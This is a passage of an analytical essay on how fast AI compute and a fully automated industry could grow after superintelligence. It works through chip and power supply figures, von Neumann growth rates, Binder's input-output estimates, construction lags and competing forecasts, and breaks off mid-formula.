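# Physical and industrial limits on how fast computing power could grow after superintelligence

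## What computing power consists of and how fast it grows today

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out calculations. In AI, it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and developers use it to train models and then to run them for users. With more compute, developers can build larger models and run more copies of each at once.

Interest in the limits on computing power comes from a possible feedback loop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could direct the building of chip factories, power plants and data centres, which would allow more AI to run and direct more building. AGI is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, including science and engineering. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and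 takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. Which of these happens depends partly on how much hardware people or machines can build in a year.

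### From quartz to data centre

An AI chip begins as quartz. Producers remove the oxygen in electric furnaces, purify the remaining silicon and grow it into large crystals, which they saw into wafers, thin discs usually 30 centimetres across. A chip factory (a "fab") then spends months building circuits on each wafer, layer by layer. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Taiwan's TSMC makes most leading AI chips, working from designs by Nvidia, Google and others. AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue by July 2026 (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). AI chip production therefore still has some room to grow by taking over capacity now used for phone and laptop chips, before it depends on new fabs alone.

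The processors need fast memory beside them, which other companies make on separate wafers. The industry measures AI compute in gigawatts, according to how much power the chips and their data centres draw. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated how many wafers a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation requires. His interviewer in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel, recalled the estimate as 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. By that estimate, memory takes nearly three times as many wafers as the processors.

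Manufacturers mount the finished chips in servers and stack the servers in racks the size of a fridge. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how liquid coolant runs through metal plates in the rack and passes its heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Less than half of the power an AI data centre consumes goes to the AI chips. Cooling takes a significant share of the rest, and networking and power distribution also use some of it. The electricity comes from the grid or, where operators can't get a connection soon enough, from gas turbines on the site.

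A gigawatt of continuous power would supply about 830,000 average American households, each using about 29 kilowatt-hours a day. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles a public register of AI data centres from satellite images and permits. The largest one listed is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing equipment alone draws 1.25 gigawatts. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

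### How the growth factors multiply

Total compute follows from a simple accounting identity:

compute = power × operations per joule × share of time in use

A watt is one joule per second, so power multiplied by operations per joule gives operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the draw rises to about 1,700 watts when the chip's share of the servers, network and cooling is included. At that rate, one gigawatt supports about 590,000 H100s, which at full load perform 1.2×10^21 operations a second. AI data centres consume 60 to 80% of their rated power on average, because some chips are idle or down for maintenance. At 70%, a one-gigawatt data centre performs about 8×10^20 operations a second.

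Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. If power doubles every year and operations per joule double every two years (a factor of 1.41 a year), compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.41, or about 2.8, each year. The share of time in use adds little over the long run because it cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 70% to 100% would give a one-time gain of 1.4-fold, about as much as one year of improvement in operations per joule.

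Growth this fast is easier to think about as a doubling time. A quantity growing continuously at a rate of *g* per year doubles every 0.69/*g* years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Growth of 2.8-fold a year corresponds to *g* = 1.04, or a doubling every eight months.

The assumptions in this example are close to what the largest sites have achieved. Epoch AI reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). This implies that efficiency grew 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years. Efficiency grew more slowly over a longer period. Epoch AI found that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power use doubled each year, so efficiency grew only 1.25-fold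 a year. If power doubles every year, 2.8-fold annual growth in computing capacity is therefore towards the upper end of what to expect, and 2.5-fold is a reasonable lower figure.

### Stock and annual output

The stock is all the compute in operation, and annual output is what the industry adds in a year. Fabs, packaging plants and construction crews limit annual output. How much work AI can do depends on the stock.

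Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled within the year, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old. The capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. If installation takes one to two quarters after sale, only 12 to 16 million were running at the end of 2025.

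A stock this young keeps growing for a while even if annual output stops growing. If the industry had held output at its 2025 level, the total sold would still have risen from 20 million to 33 million in 2026 and 47 million in 2027, but the annual growth factor would have fallen from 3 to about 1.7 and then 1.4. In the long run, the stock can grow only as fast as annual output does, so growth in output is the more useful measure.

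That growth has slowed since 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 they have grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Epoch AI cautions that an apparent further slowdown in the latest quarters is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume.

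### The starting point in late 2026

No complete count of installed gigawatts exists, but several partial counts roughly agree. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, close to New York State's peak demand. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility. Because chips take time to install, perhaps 20 of those gigawatts were running at that point. In August 2026 Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that 2026 would add about 30 more. That would bring the total to about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2026, or 60 counting chips not yet installed.

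The data-centre register provides a rough check. According to Epoch AI, it now covers 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. In September it covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Dividing 20.4 by 0.44 gives a world total of 46 gigawatts, but this estimate is crude because the register's coverage has grown since September and newer sites do more computing per watt. Patel may have a larger total in mind, since he said that the 2026 additions did not double the installed watts, which implies that more than 30 gigawatts were installed at the start of the year.

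Patel expects about 50 gigawatts of additions in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, and treats 80 as the upper bound. Starting from 50 gigawatts, his figures give:

| Year | Added (GW) | Stock at year's end (GW) | Growth of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 30 | about 50 | 2 to 2.5× |
| 2027 | 50 | about 100 | 2× |
| 2028 | 70–80 | 170–180 | 1.7–1.8× |

So even a very bullish analyst expects growth in electrical power to fall below a doubling per year by 2028. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, compute would grow about 2.8-fold in 2027 and 2.4- to 2.5-fold in 2028.

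Patel's own estimate of efficiency is much higher. He credits the newest chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon with three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. If that held for raw operations, adding 30 gigawatts of these chips to 30 gigawatts of older ones would have at least quadrupled world compute in 2026. Li reported in November, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that raw operations grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Patel is probably describing that kind of useful output. Both growth rates can be right, so anyone who quotes one for compute should say which they mean.

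Individual developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It could grow this fast because the leading labs held a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If two labs with a 20% share quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years and could then grow little faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, continuing to quadruple after that would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. This spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so it could grow that fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic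 growth dramatically.

Two earlier forecasts proved too low on power within two or three years, which gives some idea of how far to trust such projections. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It judged a run of 2×10^29 operations feasible, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, and expected power to become the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. Its central projection was that AI data centres in the United States would reach about 30 gigawatts in 2030, up from 3 in North America at the end of 2023. The country has probably passed 30 already, because about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to the customs analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection, and 72% of 50 gigawatts is 36. Ostrovsky now projects that the trend will reach 100 gigawatts in the United States by the end of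 the decade. The research organisation RAND, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. On Patel's numbers, the world will pass 68 well before the end of 2027.

### Trends, rebuilt industry and physics

People often conflate three questions about the limits of computing power: how much there will be if current trends continue, how much today's technology could provide if people rebuilt industry for growth, and how much physics allows.

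Patel's forecast of 70 to 80 gigawatts for 2028 reflects current trends. It depends on what thousands of firms have decided to build based on their beliefs about demand, which lag behind actual demand. Carl Zeiss, for example, makes the mirrors inside ASML's EUV machines. Patel told Dwarkesh that at the start of 2026 the company didn't think it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, but by August it did. Patel agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would raise the number further, provided someone did the same for every other company in the supply chain. He doesn't expect anyone to do so in the next few years, because the world is short of capital.

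Current orders therefore don't show how fast a rebuilt industry could grow with today's technology. Estimating that requires assuming that steel, machine tools, power equipment and chips all go first to making more of themselves, then working out how long a set of factories would need to produce a second set. AGI would supply the engineers and planners that such a conversion would otherwise have to train. Building the factories and running each batch of wafers through a fab would still take time.

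Physics sets much looser bounds. Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than three million times what all AI data centres can draw today, and chips still use far more than the minimum energy a calculation requires. ASML's delivery schedule reflects current trends and the supply of sunlight is a physical limit, but neither establishes how quickly computing power could expand after superintelligence. That depends mostly on how fast factories can make more factories.

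## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

A second factory doubles output only if it has a second set of workers. A single firm can hire them away from other firms, but a whole country can't, so beyond some point extra machines stand idle or save each worker only a little time. Americans therefore have little reason to invest more than they do. They consume about four-fifths of what the country produces, as Damon Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

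If machines could do all the work of building and running machines, industry could use its output to build more factories and more robots to staff them, and growth would compound. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calls this an industrial explosion.

A fully automated industry requires capable robots as well as AGI, and Binder expects AGI to supply them. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have used remote manipulators for skilled work with radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that fairly simple hardware can do such work under competent control. Today's robots still lack dexterity, and Binder's argument that AGI would fix this is plausible but untested. The growth calculations below start after this problem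 has been solved.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. A machine in a workshop produces two new machines a year, each of which takes 10 tonnes of steel. The same machine in a steel mill produces 20 tonnes of steel a year. Ore, power and labour are free. If an owner of 100 machines puts 50 in the mill and 50 in the workshop, the mill makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, enough for the 100 machines the workshop can make. The stock of machines therefore grows at a rate of 100% a year. Because each new machine starts work at once, the growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

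No other split produces as many new machines. With 80 machines in the mill and 20 in the workshop, the workshop can build only 40 new machines a year, and three-quarters of the steel is left over. With 20 in the mill and 80 in the workshop, there is only enough steel for 40 new machines a year.

Counting machine-time gives the same answer. A new machine takes half a year of one machine's time in the workshop, plus another half-year in the mill for its steel. One machine therefore needs a year to copy itself, and the growth rate is one divided by that time, or 1 per year. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.9. If the mills become ten times as productive and wear is ignored, the copying time falls to 0.55 years and the growth rate rises to 1.8. Growth less than doubles because the workshop is as slow as before.

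With hundreds of industries the bookkeeping needs matrices, but the principle is the same:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as steel, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment and buildings each industry holds per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital needed to expand everything at rate g. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees a single highest g and a single mix of industries that achieves it.

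### Binder's calculation from American data

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles, applies this equation to the United States. It mainly uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries bought from the others. Binder combined these with official figures for private industry's equipment and buildings, worth about $27 trillion, and added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants. The calculation assumes that AI and robots do all the work, that all output goes into growth, and that technology otherwise stays the same.

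How fast the industry could copy itself depends heavily on how many hours a week its machines run, since many American plants stand idle at night and on weekends. Binder used a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity to compare four cases. The survey's "emergency" level is what managers say their plants could produce if they ran around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

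| How plants run | Growth per year, free labour | Growth, central cost of robots and compute | Growth, ten times that cost | Doubling time at central cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week, no pauses | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

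Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than human crews, but equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000, assuming production on the scale of the car industry. A robot working nearly nonstop in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Binder estimates that humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500.

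Binder bases the cost of replacing human thinking on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a computer running continuously needs 0.23×10^15 operations a second to replace one worker. Binder assumes that an eight-chip server performs 30×10^15, enough to replace about 130 workers, and costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre. At the more usual rating of 2×10^15 for each H100 chip, the same server would replace about 70. This makes little difference to the result, since raising the cost of both robots and compute tenfold only lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the tenfold case doesn't cover all of it.

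Robots and data centres matter so little because they are a small part of what a fast-growing economy has to make. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Most of the work goes into buildings and heavy equipment that are used to make more of both. Construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

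A rate of 0.79 per year means output grows 2.2-fold annually, which is slower than AI compute has been growing. Compute can outpace it partly because chips keep improving and partly because AI is still a small part of the world economy, so its builders can outbid other industries for steel, transformers and electricians. The von Neumann rate applies when industry must produce everything it needs to grow, with no outside economy to draw from.

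Other industrial countries seem to give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 in this calculation, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed one. All these estimates assume that every industry can keep expanding using its present recipe, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

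### What construction lags do to growth

The analysis so far assumes that a factory starts producing as soon as its materials exist. Real factories take months or years to build, and a fast-growing economy loses a lot of potential output during that time.

The effect is easiest to see with a single kind of capital. Let K be the stock and *a* its productivity, meaning the new capital that each unit produces in a year. If capital takes a time T to build, what enters service today comes from the smaller stock that existed T years ago:

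dK/dt = a·K(t − T)

Under steady growth at rate g, K is proportional to exp(gt), and the stock T years ago was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT). Dividing both sides by K gives

g = a·exp(−gT)

Because g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With *a* = 1 and T = 2 years, a guess of 0.43 gives exp(−0.86), or 0.42, so the answer is just under 0.43. Without the lag, g would be 1, so the lag lengthens the doubling time from 8 months to 20.

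Now make the capital ten times as productive. Without a lag, growth would also rise tenfold. With a two-year lag it rises only to about 1.1, because faster growth makes each year of waiting cost more. The same formula gives these growth rates and doubling times for other cases:

| Productivity (*a*) | No lag | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 (8 months) | 0.82 (10 months) | 0.43 (20 months) |
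| 10 | 10 (25 days) | 3.8 (2.2 months) | 1.1 (7.5 months) |
| 100 | 100 (2.5 days) | 9.4 (27 days) | 2.0 (4 months) |

Once the lag is long compared with the doubling time, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of productivity, so a superintelligence would gain more from building faster than from designing more productive machines. If productivity starts at tenfold and the lag at two years, another tenfold gain in productivity multiplies the growth rate by 1.8, while cutting the lag to three months multiplies it by 3.5.

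The lag in the formula is only about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually and the last ones go in just before the factory opens. A two-year lag therefore corresponds to a project of about four years, which is slow for a car plant. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to three to six months.

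Binder's full model uses average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. It also doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, to allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. At emergency utilisation, the extra capital lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, and the lags lower it to 0.59, a doubling every 1.2 years. If plants never stop, the growth rate after both adjustments is 0.95 a year, a doubling about every nine months. The lags slow growth relatively little here because they are still short compared with the doubling time.

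### Choosing production methods for speed

These figures also assume that robots would keep running factories designed around human workers and American wages. Binder dropped that assumption in the third part of the series, but still used only methods that exist or once existed.

Robots don't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these and cutting lags to the shortest that builders have already achieved brings growth to 0.88 per year. AI managers could also bring average plants closer to the best ones, though Binder counts only about a third of the measured gap as closable through better management.

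Other savings come from building things to wear out sooner. A machine designed to last 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. If the economy doubles every year, it is a thousand times larger after ten years, and the machine's last two decades of service hardly matter. A cheaper machine that lasts a few years would be a better use of the steel. Cheap labour would also reduce the need for equipment. Binder puts the cost of robots and compute at roughly 8% of the wage they replace, so factories that now use few people and a lot of equipment would do better with many robots and little equipment. Together, these changes raise growth to 1.28.

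Binder also considered past production methods. American industry used to rely more on labour and less on capital, and the von Neumann rate calculated from its input-output tables has more than halved since 1947. If industries could make each of 97 comparable products by the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and also used shorter-lived capital and better management, growth would reach 1.7 to 1.8.

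Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months. The slower end has much better support. The rate is 1.12 per year, a doubling in a little over seven months, if the calculation leaves out human amenities and borrows old methods only for goods that can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Much faster growth depends partly on how cheaply each type of equipment could be built, and Binder's most optimistic version relies on engineering guesses by the AI model Claude rather than measurements. The estimate of how far industry would switch to robot labour is also shaky, because economists have only observed how firms respond to small changes in wages, and here the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

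### From yearly doublings to days or weeks

Better technology could in principle let industry copy itself much faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wearing cameras and microphones would get instructions from AI systems that also plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms, while people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. They multiply these factors and round the result to a tenfold gain in physical output. This is a one-time gain, since people can only work so efficiently. The factors are loose guesses based on differences between average and top performers today.

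In the second stage, robots take over physical work and growth begins to compound. The paper estimates the initial speed in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year adds value worth about half of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which the paper estimates AI management would shorten to about one. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The paper lengthens this to between one and two years because new factories would also be needed, then shortens it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. The main text gives a final estimate of about a year, while an appendix gives "a few years". The estimate is less precise than Binder's calculation and not fully independent of it, since the paper credits Binder with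 suggesting the first method.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of the robot population to double after the population has doubled one to five times. If this typically takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and so on. The total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. In practice, growth would stop when some resource ran out. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10^14 robots, a billion times as many as have been built. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, by which point the doubling time would have fallen from a year to about nine hours.

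The estimate of hours isn't meant literally, and the same arithmetic gives less than a second at the optimistic end of the range. Experience curves describe costs. Cheaper robots raise the productivity *a* in the lag formula but don't by themselves shorten the lag T. If productivity rose a thousandfold, the doubling time would be 15 days if new capital still took three months to enter service, and almost three months if it took two years. Doubling in days would therefore also require industry to build things in days, which the experience curves don't establish.

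### Microbes, rats and machines built atom by atom

The case for such short lags comes from biology. Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains because they consider bacteria, some of which double within hours, too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think the limit for machines is likely days or weeks. They expect the third stage, nanotechnology, to approach that limit.

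Being small helps things copy themselves quickly. A cube one-tenth as wide has ten times as much surface for its mass, so it can take in material and energy ten times faster per unit of mass. The distances inside it are also shorter. An industry of very small machines might share these advantages.

Flies and rats are poor evidence for how fast a whole economy could grow, though. Their populations double in days or weeks only when food is plentiful, and other organisms have already done the slow work of making that food. A rat colony living on grain is like a car plant with unlimited deliveries of finished parts, whereas self-copying industry has to start from ore, air and sunlight.

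Cyanobacteria and microalgae are a fairer comparison, since they build themselves from light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours in good conditions, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. So physics allows very fast copying from raw ingredients. But Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. An economy also needs furnaces, power lines and chips, which algae don't make.

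Atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would place individual atoms or molecules, might work as fast as cells while making a wider range of products. Binder leaves it out of the main estimates as speculative, but considers how it would affect energy supply. The system would still have to store power overnight and transmit it, and making the materials for storage and transmission takes energy. Binder concludes that it would need weeks to double if it sent power across a country. If it made and used everything on the spot, energy requirements alone couldn't rule out doubling in several days.

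In Binder's model of present-day technology, making all energy free raises maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth, much as the workshop did in the two-industry example. Binder suspects that complex products with long supply chains, such as robots and chips, could be harder to speed up than energy or bulk materials. It is therefore physically conceivable that some parts of industry could double in weeks, but nobody has shown a design for an economy that can make its own chips and double that fast.

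### Possible growth and likely growth

These are all estimates of how fast industry could grow if its owners tried to maximise growth. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder had addressed several versions of this objection a few weeks earlier. If one task in 20 resisted automation, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks in that time. Slow adoption would only delay the explosion. Governments could forbid it, but Binder expects at least one to allow it, because that country would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours.

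Binder's answer on automation is the strongest, although it assumes the freed workers can do the remaining work and are in the right places. The answer on regulation is a prediction about politics, which input-output tables can't support. Countries have sometimes chosen not to use profitable technologies, and a ban enforced by a few powerful states might last for several doubling times even if it eventually failed.

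People might also choose to consume more and grow more slowly. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. In a standard economic model of saving, which weighs consumption now against consumption later, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, or one doubling every 2.2 years. Competition would push towards more reinvestment. If two countries start with equal output and can each grow at 0.8 per year, one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

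Grilo's point holds for the calculation itself, which assumes full automation and heavy reinvestment and can't be used to estimate how likely either is. It does show that anyone who expects slow growth even after full automation needs to explain what would hold industry back. Shortages of capital goods don't seem to be enough, at least once industry has the right mix of factories.

In a discussion of the first article, Binder, posting as djbinder, distinguished how fast the existing stock of factories could grow from how fast a stock optimised for growth could. The von Neumann rate measures only the second. Binder doubted that chipmaking would limit an optimised economy, because chips are a small share of its capital and industry could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. But Binder conceded that a chip bottleneck might not show up in the tables if it were inside a larger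 industry.

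## The first years of converting today's economy

Compared with Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, the United States makes very little machinery and metal. Most American output, such as health care, housing and restaurant meals, can't be used to build a factory, and the country has few robots that could work in one. If AGI arrived tomorrow, industry would at first grow much more slowly than its maximum rate (the von Neumann rate). It would approach that rate only as builders added the missing machine shops, mills and power plants.

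### Starting from a small automated sector

Binder models the conversion in two ways. The simpler model follows a fully automated sector that starts from nothing and reinvests everything it makes. Investors also put a fixed share of GDP into it each year, in the form of machines and materials from the ordinary economy. If K is the sector's capital, g its von Neumann growth rate, Y today's GDP and s the share of GDP invested, then

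dK/dt = gK + sY

and the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the whole of today's economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes c dollars of capital, that happens after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

In the United States, c is roughly 3, and 0.6 per year is a reasonable value for g. Americans spend about 13% of GDP on new buildings, equipment and housing. Little else they produce would help the automated sector, so 13% is a rough upper limit on s. At that limit, gc/s is 13.8 and the logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7. Dividing by g gives a doubling time for output of 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, the logarithm is 7.5 and doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder gives about five and twelve years.

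So 130 times less investment less than triples the wait. Each halving of s adds at most the time the sector takes to double, which is 1.2 years here. The growth rate matters much more than s. The value of c is also cautious, because capital that can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year must produce at least 60 cents of output per dollar, compared with 33 cents for American capital as a whole. Using 60 cents makes both dates about a year earlier.

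### Rebuilding the mix of industries

The second model divides the American economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its existing plant allows. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are now.

According to the turnpike theorem, a standard result in growth economics, the best long-run plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and switch to the desired product near the end. The plan is therefore largely the same whatever the planner ultimately wants to produce.

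Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is tiny today compared with the resources the economy could divert to it. Utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest to double of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, since everything takes energy to make.

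If plants keep their current operating hours and new capital starts producing immediately, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double, another 1.9 years to double again and another 1.5 years to double a third time. If plants run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance, these times fall to 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. Construction lags offset much of that gain. The table assumes round-the-clock operation and shows how many years electricity output takes to double, then how many more it takes to double again.

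| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as is useful | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

In Binder's main estimate, electricity output would double in about four years and again in about two more. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed this up, because the industries that make capital goods couldn't expand any faster.

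Scrapping existing buildings and equipment wouldn't help much either. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, mostly in sectors such as housing, shops and health care that are far larger than a fast-growing economy would need. But people are using most of these assets, and a house contains little that a machine shop can use. Even if builders could recover every component at full value, electricity supply would double only a few months sooner.

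The model's dates could be too early because it assumes robots that already work well and a planner who invests from the first day, whereas early robot crews would have to learn to build and real investors would hesitate. The dates could also be too late because the model starts from an economy close to today's. By the time AGI can run everything, the boom in data centres and automation may already have enlarged the industries that growth needs. Binder doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

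### Robots and AI-directed workers

Robots start from a very low base. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been built as of 2025. The most produced model, SoftBank's Pepper, accounted for about 27,000 of them. The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently doubled in six years, or about 12% growth a year.

In Binder's model, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run around the clock. Growing from 100,000 to 20 million in four years requires doubling about every six months, which is faster than the 10 to 16 months Epoch AI found for established types of robot. However, Epoch AI judged in 2025 that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. At 10 million a year, the total would pass 20 million in two years. Binder's figure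 of 20 million therefore looks achievable, but only after manufacturers have built the first large robot factories.

In the meantime, people would do much of the physical work. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, which would make it worthwhile to use idle factory capacity and might draw more people into factory jobs. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold rests on a few productivity studies. In one study of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, and in a similar study they would produce 1.9 times the average. Across three papers, firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations for firms because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment.

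Multiplying the gains for workers and firms probably overstates the total by counting some gains twice, since well-run firms are productive partly because their employees are. The estimate also depends on output doubling when the manual workforce doubles, which wouldn't happen if the new workers had to share the old machines. Elsewhere in the same paper, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI management would make physical capital only two to four times as productive, because a sixfold gain (twofold from workers, threefold from firms) seemed too high given how long new factories take to build.

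Even a twofold gain would matter, since it would equal the first doubling in Binder's model and might arrive sooner. It would help most in construction and assembly, which depend heavily on skill and organisation. Better instructions wouldn't help operators get more electricity from a power plant already running at full output, so electricity could limit this stage too.

### Tasks that still need people

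*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case that growth would stay slow for decades. It models production as a chain of tasks in which abundance in one task can only partly make up for scarcity in another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. If σ is zero, production needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is one or more, unlimited output from a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

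Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share h of all costs, while the output of the other tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − h))^(σ/(1 − σ))

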